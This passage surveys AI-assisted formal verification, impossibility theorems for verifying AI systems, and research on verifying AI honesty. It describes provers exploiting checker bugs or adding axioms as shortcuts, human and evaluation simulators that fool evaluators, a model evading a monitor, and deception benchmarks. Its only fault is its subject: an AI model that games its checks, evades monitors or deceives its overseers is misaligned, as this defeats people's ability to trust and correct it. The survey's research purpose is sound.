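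Progress since then has been fast. Kan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general programming agent, the statements of 4,257 lemmas from the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs that share memory. The agent had up to thirty attempts at each lemma, using the error messages from failed attempts. It proved all of them, as well as 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in other, generally easier collections. But experts had already chosen Iris's definitions and broken the work into lemmas, which is a large part of verifying anything new. The Iris proofs had also been public for years, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

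*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, a 2026 experience report, describes how researchers guided Claude Code through a new correctness proof for one stage of a compiler without writing any of the Rocq proof themselves. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software, including cryptography, together with its proofs. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. For most of the code, though, the proofs ruled out only run-time errors, and ordinary tests or human review found some defects that the proofs had missed.

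The largest effort so far applied proof to software that was not designed for it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The work started from existing tests that feed random inputs to a library and check for crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs cover only the functions the tests call, and they assume that a model of the processor and of Linux is accurate.

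The saving in money is less clear than the saving in expert time. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, a 2026 paper on cheaper proof agents, estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals with an existing agent would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in fees. The original kernel and proof cost about $3 million, at $362 per line. But the estimate multiplies the number of goals by an average price of $12.60 per goal from other benchmarks, and nobody ran the experiment. Prices also depend heavily on how an agent allocates its attempts. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, an October 2026 paper, reports a system that chooses which goals to work on next and cuts costs by up to 30.9% relative to the strongest alternative, while proving at least as much.

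Language models may help as much with maintaining proofs as with writing new ones. A small change to a program can break proofs in many places, and the software consultancy Tweag (2026) describes this as one of the largest burdens of formal proof and finds language models a great help with it. In the earlier seL4 project, a small optimization took a day to write and two or three days to verify.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that proofs take less effort to write, the bottleneck is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in specifications and shim layers support their argument, because writing proofs faster would not have prevented those bugs.

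The checker also has to be more reliable when AI writes the proofs. Kan and colleagues had to block shortcuts such as adding the desired conclusion as an axiom or marking an unfinished proof as accepted. A bug in the kernel would be harder to guard against. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean, another widely used proof assistant, had a soundness bug that could make it accept an invalid proof. A human author would be unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident, but an AI agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts something might.

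## Which impossibility theorems apply to verifying AI, and how far do they reach?

An AI model is a computer program, so the limits on verifying programs also apply to AI. Researchers have applied these limits to language models and to systems that rewrite themselves, and have proved further theorems about how much computation it takes to verify a neural network. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the system and about what the verifier can do, so the theorems support a weaker conclusion than the one some researchers draw, which is that nobody will ever verify that an advanced AI system is safe.

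### Rice's theorem and the outputs of language models

Companies that deploy language models often put a filter between the model and the user to block outputs that break their rules. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out when such a filter can be perfect. The paper defines a policy as a set of forbidden strings and a guard as a program that passes or blocks each output. A guard is a verifier of single outputs. It is sound if it never passes a forbidden output and complete if it passes every permitted one.

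The main theorem assumes that the model can produce every finite string in response to some prompt. Under this assumption, a sound and complete guard exists exactly when a program can decide which strings the policy forbids. If such a program exists, the guard can run it on each output. Conversely, suppose a sound and complete guard exists, and take any string w. We can run the model on one prompt after another, with every possible setting of its random choices, until it outputs w, and then check whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce every string, so this procedure decides the policy.

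A perfect guard is therefore possible only if the policy is decidable. A list of banned phrases is decidable. A policy that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one is undecidable by Gödel's first theorem, and a policy that forbids programs that would perform a harmful action when run is undecidable by a version of Rice's theorem. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used a similar reduction from the halting problem to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence. If a policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

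Amer and colleagues also describe a way to prevent harmful actions without predicting them. A monitor watches the program as it runs and stops it if its next action is on a list of harmful ones. If the monitor detects each action in time, it prevents every listed action and never interferes otherwise. It does not help when the harm lies in text the program delivers, because the monitor would then have to judge the text, as a guard does.

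### Finite systems and self-modifying systems

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) draws a much broader conclusion. It defines AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without limit, so Rice's theorem applies. One reply is that real hardware is finite, so a verifier could in principle check every state the hardware can reach. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for any one finite system but denies that it gives a general method, citing Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure.

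The proof assigns each program a sentence describing a complete run that ends in a halt. The sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts. A method for recognizing what holds in every finite structure would therefore also recognize the programs that never halt, and no such method exists. So a verifier can settle a safety property for each fixed hardware configuration, but no procedure settles every such property for all configurations at once.

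Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as an operation that turns each version of a system into the next, and proves that for some of these operations, no procedure can decide, for every starting system, whether the next modification will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, keeping the same safety status after a modification. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

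That inference seems wrong, because the theorem rules out a test that works for every starting system, but a particular system may still have a proof. For example, a program might add a fact to its database every night and delete all digits from its answers before printing them. If the nightly update can change only the database, induction on the number of nights proves that no answer will ever contain a digit, even though the program's behavior never stops changing.

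### How hard is it to verify a neural network?

Undecidability results concern programs with unlimited time and memory. A simple neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so its verification problem is decidable, and the question is how long verification takes. The standard example is a ReLU network, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

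In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region makes such a network violate a simple condition, like keeping its output below a limit. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is among the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class and prove that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

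The verification problem is in NP because a network becomes a linear function once we know which units are on and which are off, and a computer can then find a violation quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits. To show that no method is fast on every network unless P = NP, we can translate the NP-complete problem 3-SAT into a question about networks. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))) equals 1 when this condition holds and 0 when it fails. A network can add up these values for all the conditions, and further units can force each input to be 0 or 1. Finding an input for which the total equals the number of conditions then solves the 3-SAT problem.

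Language models are built on transformers, which read sequences of varying length. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified transformer in which each position takes information from the single position that scores highest. They asked whether a given transformer of this kind accepts any input at all. In a safety check, "accepts" might mean "gives a forbidden answer". They proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory exponential in the size of its input. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, whether or not P = NP.

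The proof uses a puzzle in which a grid must be filled with tiles whose touching edges match. The grid has 2^N columns and as many rows as needed. A transformer of size polynomial in N can check a solution written as one long string, because each tile comes with its column number in N binary digits. To compare a tile with its neighbor in the previous row, the transformer looks back to the most recent tile with the same column number. It therefore accepts some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

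The same construction gives transformers of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. Even for n = 10, no real model will read an input that long. If we ask only about inputs that fit in a model's context window, the problem is in NP, because we can check a suggested input by running the transformer on it. Bergsträßer and colleagues also found restricted transformers that are easier to verify, and they propose looking for others that cannot count so high. They also report that in 2026 Sälzer and colleagues proved verification undecidable for transformers closer to those in use, if the transformers' numbers can have unlimited precision.

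### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

NP-completeness does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be, so computer scientists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for that. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes it as the claim that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case. More exactly, the hypothesis is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some problems with n variables.

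On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. According to Aaronson (2026), the model's algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by a Claude model and formalized in Lean. As n grows, the exponent in both running times falls below any fixed fraction of n.

Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that every lower bound that assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), or its stronger version SETH, has lost its support. ETH can therefore no longer be used to argue that exact verification of ReLU networks must take exponential time. Claims of exponential hardness also need more than evidence that no polynomial-time procedure exists. Gumbau Mezquita asserts that some specifications have no subexponential verification procedure if P differs from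 PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures.

The proof of Katz and colleagues is unaffected, because it translates one problem into another and does not depend on how long 3-SAT takes to solve. The undecidability theorems and the EXPSPACE result for transformers also stand. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that refuting the hypothesis does not prove that P = NP. Verification tools will not become faster either. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in any computer's memory.

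### Systems that never make false claims

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan ask what an AI system could do if people already knew it was reliable. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning, even if it may answer "don't know". A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

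The proof is a version of the halting argument, and its simplest form appears in their earlier paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Suppose a system A checks whether programs halt, and A always finishes. Let g be a program that runs A to check whether g itself halts. If A outputs yes, g loops forever, and if A outputs anything else, g stops at once. An accurate A can never output yes for g, because the answer would be false. So g halts, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove it, but A cannot give that answer.

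The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or may run forever, and Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to other properties, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state. Another version applies to finite computations. Given a time limit T, it constructs a program that does not halt within T steps. Someone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps itself. The problem remains even if A is allowed to give probabilities that may be off by up to 0.25. If A always finishes, there is a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 on which A never gives an answer.

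The human's advantage over A comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate. Without that assumption, the human has proved only that if A is accurate, then g halts, and a system that writes proofs could prove that too. This resembles Gödel's second theorem, in which a theory F proves "if Cons(F), then G" but cannot prove Cons(F). If the human's trust is mistaken, the conclusion about g may be false. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior to AI in general. They also note that a new system could solve g, although a similar program could be built around that system. An accurate and trusted system could still answer many useful questions.

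### Agarwal's trilemma

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier of AI systems can be sound, complete and fast at once, where "fast" means that it runs in time polynomial in the size of the system. The first reason, which the paper calls the semantic barrier, is that a sound and complete verifier would have to solve an NP-hard problem for ReLU networks and an undecidable one for systems as powerful as Turing machines. The second, the statistical barrier, is that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and these cannot establish how a system behaves on infinitely many.

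Agarwal illustrates the statistical barrier with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than its single parameter, θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when x is above 0.04 and at most 0.06. A verifier that tests no input in that range gets the same outputs from both systems, so it must either approve the misaligned one, which makes it unsound, or reject the aligned one, which makes it incomplete.

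Agarwal also derives a lower bound on the range of aligned systems a sound verifier must reject. Any n inputs leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide somewhere between 0 and 1. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, the verifier must reject every system in the aligned half, which is at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

This bound depends on placing the boundary after the verifier has chosen its inputs. In practice the boundary is part of the specification, and a verifier that knows it can test the system with a single query, x = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05.

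A more serious problem is that the statistical barrier assumes the verifier can only query the system. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system as input, so it can read the parameters and doesn't need to query anything. In the example, it reads θ and compares it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast even though there are infinitely many inputs. Exact solvers for ReLU networks also use the weights to reason about whole regions of inputs. If P = NP, a verifier could do this in polynomial time, so Agarwal is mistaken that the statistical barrier would remain.

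The semantic barrier still holds, though for ReLU networks it depends on P ≠ NP, while for unrestricted programs it needs no unproved assumption. The statistical argument still applies to anyone who can only test a model from outside, such as a customer using a chat window. Agarwal also says that any two of the three properties can be achieved together. This is true for ReLU networks, where exact solvers are sound and complete but sometimes very slow, but not for unrestricted programs, where no verifier can be both sound and complete, however long it runs.

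In a small experiment in the paper, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs, 32 hidden ReLU units and one output to give at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. It reached 95% accuracy on a grid of test points. Agarwal applied interval bound propagation to ten nested boxes covering from 4% to 100% of the region. This method pushes intervals through the network, much as the interval analyzer did with an ordinary program. It proved the property for boxes covering up to 49% of the region. For boxes covering 64% or more, it was inconclusive, and for the whole region it could show only that the output was at least 0.0002.

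Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but it is weak evidence. A network with 95% accuracy may not satisfy the property everywhere, and if it does not, the verifier was right to withhold approval. An exact check would have been easy. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. The network is linear in each region, so calculating its output at the regions' corners would have given the true minimum. Interval bound propagation uses the weights to bound the output over every point in a box, without querying the network, so it became inconclusive because intervals are imprecise, not because too few inputs were tested.

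### What follows for a particular system

Rice's theorem and the complexity results, like the halting theorem, rule out only a procedure that works for every system in a class, so the seL4 proof does not conflict with them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is skeptical about guarantees of alignment but acknowledges that these are worst-case results. Developers can also choose to build systems that are easier to verify, but the theorems do not imply that a large model trained without regard to verification will be easy to verify.

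Deployed models are also finite. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context window and limited numerical precision are not Turing-complete in the sense that Rice's theorem requires, so the relevant obstacle for them is NP-hardness. Amer and colleagues point out that if a model's outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many are forbidden, so a perfect guard exists in principle, one that checks each output against a list. But for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the right guard for every maximum length.

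A finite problem can still be far too large to solve. Gumbau Mezquita compares the situation to chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. A best move always exists, and exhaustive search could find it in principle, but no computer could finish that search. Finiteness removes the strict impossibility, but a solution may still take too much computation. The complexity theorems on how much is needed apply only to the worst cases.

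Proving that errors must exist also does not establish how often they occur. Amer and colleagues show this with a simple construction. For any probability distribution over a model's outputs, some finite set of strings contains, say, 99.9% of the probability. A guard could pass the permitted strings in that set and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output and would block a permitted one at most 0.1% of the time, although it would be wrong about infinitely many strings. Similarly, theorems that language models must sometimes hallucinate do not establish how often they do.

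The construction does not provide a practical guard, because someone would still have to judge every string in the set, and no single algorithm can do that for every finite set if the policy is undecidable. A low average error rate can also be misleading if attackers look for the outputs that a guard gets wrong. Amer and colleagues therefore distinguish errors under ordinary use from losses when an adversary chooses the outputs.

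### Three ways to read the theorems

Some researchers take the theorems to mean that general verification is hopeless. According to Gumbau Mezquita, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduced the term "unverifiability" in 2017 for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software and the behavior of intelligent agents. Gumbau Mezquita adopts the term and argues that generality and certifiable safety inherently conflict, so better tools will not reconcile them. Having a second AGI supervise the first would not help, since every supervisor would itself need verifying. Großmann takes a milder position. He accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions, but thinks that nobody can guarantee alignment in every setting where a system might be used. He concludes that AI safety will need continuing work and cannot be solved once and for all.

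The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew nearly the opposite practical conclusion in 2023. They argued that people should build powerful AI systems that provably satisfy human-specified requirements, and that this is the only path to guaranteed control. AI could search for the proofs and a simple program could check them, as already happens with ordinary software. Rice's theorem does not rule this out. A verifier that accepts only systems with a valid proof is sound but incomplete, because it also rejects safe systems that lack one. The theorems do not settle whether a highly capable system could come with such a proof, or whether anyone could write an adequate specification for it.

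Others treat the theorems as design specifications. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) writes that "every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule" and presents sixteen examples, each with a calculable boundary, a consequence of crossing it and a rule for designers. For example, Guo uses the number and width of a transformer's layers to calculate the depth of reasoning beyond which its accuracy falls, whereas Rice's theorem supplies no number of this sort.

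It can still guide design, though less exactly. Since a rule that depends on what a text means or causes may have no perfect guard, Amer and colleagues recommend writing such rules as tolerated error rates for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary. They also prefer controlling an agent's actions to judging in advance the text that requests them. Agarwal asks anyone making a safety claim to state which of soundness, completeness and speed it gives up, and which inputs it covers. This is good advice even without the statistical barrier, because the skeptics' theorems rule out a universal verifier, but a developer deploying one system needs a guarantee only for that system.

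## Why is honesty harder to verify than correctness?

An AI system is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes. Honesty is harder to verify because it means comparing an answer with the system's beliefs rather than with the world, and nobody can yet read those beliefs reliably from a large model. Since 2024 researchers have proved several theorems about the limits of such checks, although some of the results they present as being about honesty are about truth.

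### Honest mistakes and dishonest truths

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to decide whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. If they make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the referee is honest but not truthful. A second referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but wrongly believes that they have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. This referee is also honest but not truthful, because of a false belief rather than a lack of information.

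A dishonest referee can also be truthful. Suppose the second referee has taken a bribe too and announces the linesmen's call while believing it is false. The call is correct, so a video replay would support it. An inspector who only compared calls with replays would fault both honest referees and pass the dishonest one.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Honest answers matter most when people cannot check the facts themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case for AI. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner uses it to find actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. If an AI guards a diamond in a vault, for example, a thief might take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. A model that can predict the effects of tampering presumably represents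 the theft internally, even though the predicted picture looks normal. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the model to report such facts when asked.

Training a model to match people's answers, on questions they can answer, rewards two kinds of model equally. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a post about a contest for solutions, calls the desired behavior "direct translation", in which the model converts its own picture of the world into human terms. The undesired alternative is a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the camera images and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers when people are right. If a thief has taken the diamond and faked the images, the human simulator still answers that the diamond is safe.

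One strategy in the contest was to detect a human simulator from its internal activity. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator has to reproduce human reasoning, so an auxiliary model might be able to use that activity to predict human behavior. This test requires access to more than the model's answers.

### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

Friedl and colleagues proved in June 2026 that feedback on answers alone cannot guarantee honesty. They used causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. An arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker knows the variable's value. In one example, an AI receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine is latent for the developers, meaning that it affects the readings but they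 do not observe it. They therefore cannot make the AI's reward depend directly on sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

The AI has its own model of these variables, which may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues define an answer as honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable given its observations, and truthful if it gives the actual value. They prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations determine the answer, because such an AI's best guess is always right.

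Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even in an AI that makes mistakes. If a referee is rewarded for each call that an infallible video review confirms, the referee does best by announcing whatever seems most probable, which is the honest answer. Fallible evaluators may preserve this incentive if their errors are random and the AI cannot predict them. But if the AI can learn when the evaluators go wrong, it gets more reward by giving the answers they will accept. Friedl and colleagues prove that every AI that does this optimally is an "evaluation simulator", a generalization of the human simulator.

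Their main theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose a software engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. An AI that says whether the code is correct and an AI that says what the engineer would say then earn the same reward on every training example. They differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, and the training included no such code. If the training method may produce any AI that performs perfectly in training, it may produce the one that imitates the engineer.

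The theorem does not show how likely this is. It assumes that the training method does not favor one AI over another when both perform equally well. Real methods do favor some solutions, and they might favor honest ones. The theorem also would not apply to a method that used the model's internal activity to tell honest AIs from dishonest ones. The framework also assumes that the AI and its developers think in terms of the same variables. If an AI uses different ones, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer to a human question.

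### Honesty about uncertainty

An answer that is honest by this definition can still mislead. If an AI gives sunshine a probability of 40%, rain 30% and fog 30%, then "the sun was shining" is its honest answer, even though the AI considers it more likely false than true. People may also want a system to be honest about how sure it is. Mason and Anand argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) that nobody can verify this from a model's text alone.

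They call a model honest if, with high probability, it correctly answers questions that have an answer and declines the others. Their example is a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should report the conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it does not. Their first theorem concerns a model that sees only the question. Such a model responds the same way whether or not the study exists, so if it has a better than even chance of responding correctly in one case, it cannot have one in the other.

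The second theorem concerns a model that can also look things up, and a supervisor with limited capacity to check its answers. If a plausible invention takes more work to check than the supervisor can do, the supervisor sees the same text and gives the same reward whether or not the claim is true. Mason and Anand conclude that the model cannot learn to respond differently in the two cases. Adding supervisors does not help if each sees only what the previous one passes on.

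They propose that developers also release signals from the model's computation, above all its entropy. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a probability distribution. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many are about equally likely. Mason and Anand asked four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Without checking, 75.8% of the responses were right. Checking 30% of the responses and replacing made-up answers with abstentions raised this to 90.2% when the responses to check were chosen by entropy, and to 87.6% when they were chosen by length.

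The models also stated their confidence, which tended to be higher for invented answers than for correct ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, while entropy scored 0.757. Reversing the stated confidence gives scores between 0.64 and 0.72, so the text did contain some evidence about which answers the models had invented.

Mason and Anand's definitions fit real models only in part. They make honesty depend on whether a question has an answer, and leave out what the model believes. A model that described a nonexistent study it sincerely believed in would count as dishonest, so the theorems are about reliable answering. The first theorem also treats the model as fixed while the facts vary. If Dr. Yamamoto's study existed, it might well be in the training data, and training would then have produced a different model. The theorem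 does apply to facts that leave no trace in the training data or the question, but entropy would not help there either, because it too would be the same whether or not the study existed.

A model might learn from claims that are easy to check to abstain when a search finds no source, and then do the same for claims that are hard to check. Friedl and colleagues' theorem implies that this is not guaranteed, but Mason and Anand's proof does not rule it out. Mason and Anand also restrict their result to supervision of a model in use, since annotators during training can spend as long as they like on an example.

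Mason and Anand acknowledge that entropy measures how sure a model is of its next token, not whether a claim is true. The models had lower entropy when inventing citations than when giving real ones. A confident "I don't know" also has low entropy, so it looks the same as a confident correct answer. Whether someone could train a model to produce misleading entropy is an open question. Outsiders often cannot use entropy anyway, because providers of the most capable models typically release only text.

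### Learning to detect hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program could learn to detect hallucinations from examples. Their detector starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it, but no information about which one is real. It receives an endless series of true statements and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each example, it gives a verdict on whether the model ever hallucinates. It succeeds if all its verdicts are correct from some point on, even if it cannot identify that point.

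A detector can provably succeed exactly when a learner could identify the real world from the same examples. If a learner can identify the world, the detector can use it to test the model's statements one by one. Conversely, a learner can use a detector by going through a list of possible worlds and treating each as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually rejects any world that contains a false statement, and the learner rules out any world that lacks a true statement once that statement appears among the examples. The first world on the list to survive both tests is the real one.

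Learning theorists have known for decades that identification from true examples alone is usually impossible. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some n. Consider a model that produces every statement. We show the detector statement 1 repeatedly. It may be the only true statement, so a successful detector must eventually report a hallucination. We then show statement 2 until the detector reports one again, then statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector reports a hallucination infinitely often.

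Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give a different example as an impossible case. The statements in their example are whole numbers, and each world consists of the multiples of some number. A detector can succeed by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen, which eventually settles on the right value, and testing whether the model's outputs are multiples of it. The error does not affect their theorem.

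Detection becomes possible for every list of worlds if the examples include all statements, true and false, with correct labels. The detector reports a hallucination once it finds a statement labeled false that the model would produce. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. The support is modest, because the detector recognizes a false statement only after someone has labeled it. They leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether it still works when some are wrong. In the ELK problem, nobody can supply the labels. Existing models certainly hallucinate sometimes, so it would be more useful to detect whether the share of hallucinations exceeds some threshold, which Karbasi and colleagues suggest for future work.

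### The consistent reasoning paradox

An AI that may decline to answer can avoid errors that are unavoidable for one that always answers. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, call an AI a consistent reasoner if it solves a problem correctly regardless of phrasing. They found collections of simple problems that some AI always gets right if each problem has only one phrasing. But any AI that accepts every phrasing and always answers is wrong on infinitely many questions.

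In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest time from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. If a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, the answer is 2 seconds of the second treatment. In general, the patient should receive only the faster treatment, and if the rates are equal, any split will do. But a question may give the rates as programs that calculate them to any desired accuracy. However many digits of the two rates agree, a later digit may differ.

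A simplified version of the argument uses the AI's own code, much as Panigrahy and Sharan's halting argument does. We write a question in which the programs for a₁ and a₂ both keep giving 1/2 while they run the AI on the same question. If the AI recommends at least as much of the first treatment as of the second, the programs make a₂ slightly larger from then on. Otherwise, they make a₁ slightly larger. The AI's answer is wrong in both cases. If each problem had only one phrasing, the AI could memorize an answer for the case of equal rates and, in every other case, calculate both rates until their digits differed.

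Bastounis and colleagues also prove that checking the AI's answers is harder than solving the problems, and that a randomized checker does no better. If a randomized checker has a better than even chance of being right on each question in a set, calculating its more likely verdict for each question gives a checker that is always right on that set. Anders Hansen, a coauthor, extended this to superintelligence in an April 2026 talk. According to the announcement from the University of Cambridge (2026), such a system would either be correct with complete confidence or be no more than 50% sure. This holds only for guarantees that cover each question individually, so a checker could still be right on 95% of the questions people actually ask.

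Their trustworthy AI takes a time limit along with each question. It calculates the two rates more and more precisely, and if it finds that they differ, it replies "I know" and gives the answer with a proof. If time runs out first, it replies "I don't know". Given enough time, it solves every problem that has a single solution, but when the rates are equal it always replies "I don't know". No AI can do the same without a time limit, because it would need another way to recognize every question it can't answer, and no program can do that.

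The user can check the proof, so they can rely on the answer without knowing what the system believes. But most questions that people ask chatbots have no provable answer. The paper also reports that ChatGPT and Gemini made mistakes on short versions of the dosage problem. These mistakes probably had other causes, since the questions constructed in the impossibility proof are longer than the code of the AI that fails on them.

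### Scoring a deception detector

Other researchers are building detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity or in its replies to follow-up questions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that nobody can currently tell how well these detectors work, because scoring one requires cases known to be deceptive and cases known to be honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Labeling a case as strategic requires knowing what the system believes and wants.

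Much deception involves no strategy. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, with no idea of what its owner will think. A poker player who bluffs acts on a view of what the opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog. A model that learned to favor loan applicants of certain nationalities is harder to classify. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, so the model described the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or training may only have given it a habit of writing this way.

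Most models are reluctant to deceive, so researchers often put them in fictional scenes. In one scene from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady gaze. MASK counts this as dishonest, although the model seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The same doubt applies to a well-known test in which a model plays a trading bot and can lie to its boss about insider trading. In another test, a user who claimed to be making a bioweapon asked a question about viruses and demanded a one-letter reply. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained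 that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which does not look like an attempt to deceive.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it was not lying. Any measured rate of deception depends on how researchers label such cases.

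Smith and colleagues examined five ways around the problem. One is to look for statements that a model knows to be false, whatever its intentions, but researchers would still need to establish what it knows. Another is to use the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes an intention to deceive. This gives clear labels, but it counts deception as honest whenever the intention is unwritten, so a detector could score well just by spotting written intentions. A third is to train a chosen belief into a model and then train the model to lie about it. Researchers would have to confirm that the belief had taken hold, which is harder once the model hides it.

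Studying agents in realistic tasks can expose deception, because an agent's actions may contradict what it says. But realistic cases also have more competing explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all. The last option is to develop detectors on simple cases and hope they also work on strategic deception. They might, but nobody can test this without confirmed cases. Smith and colleagues do not think these difficulties are insurmountable, and no theorem proves that they are.

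### Internal access, labeled errors and abstention

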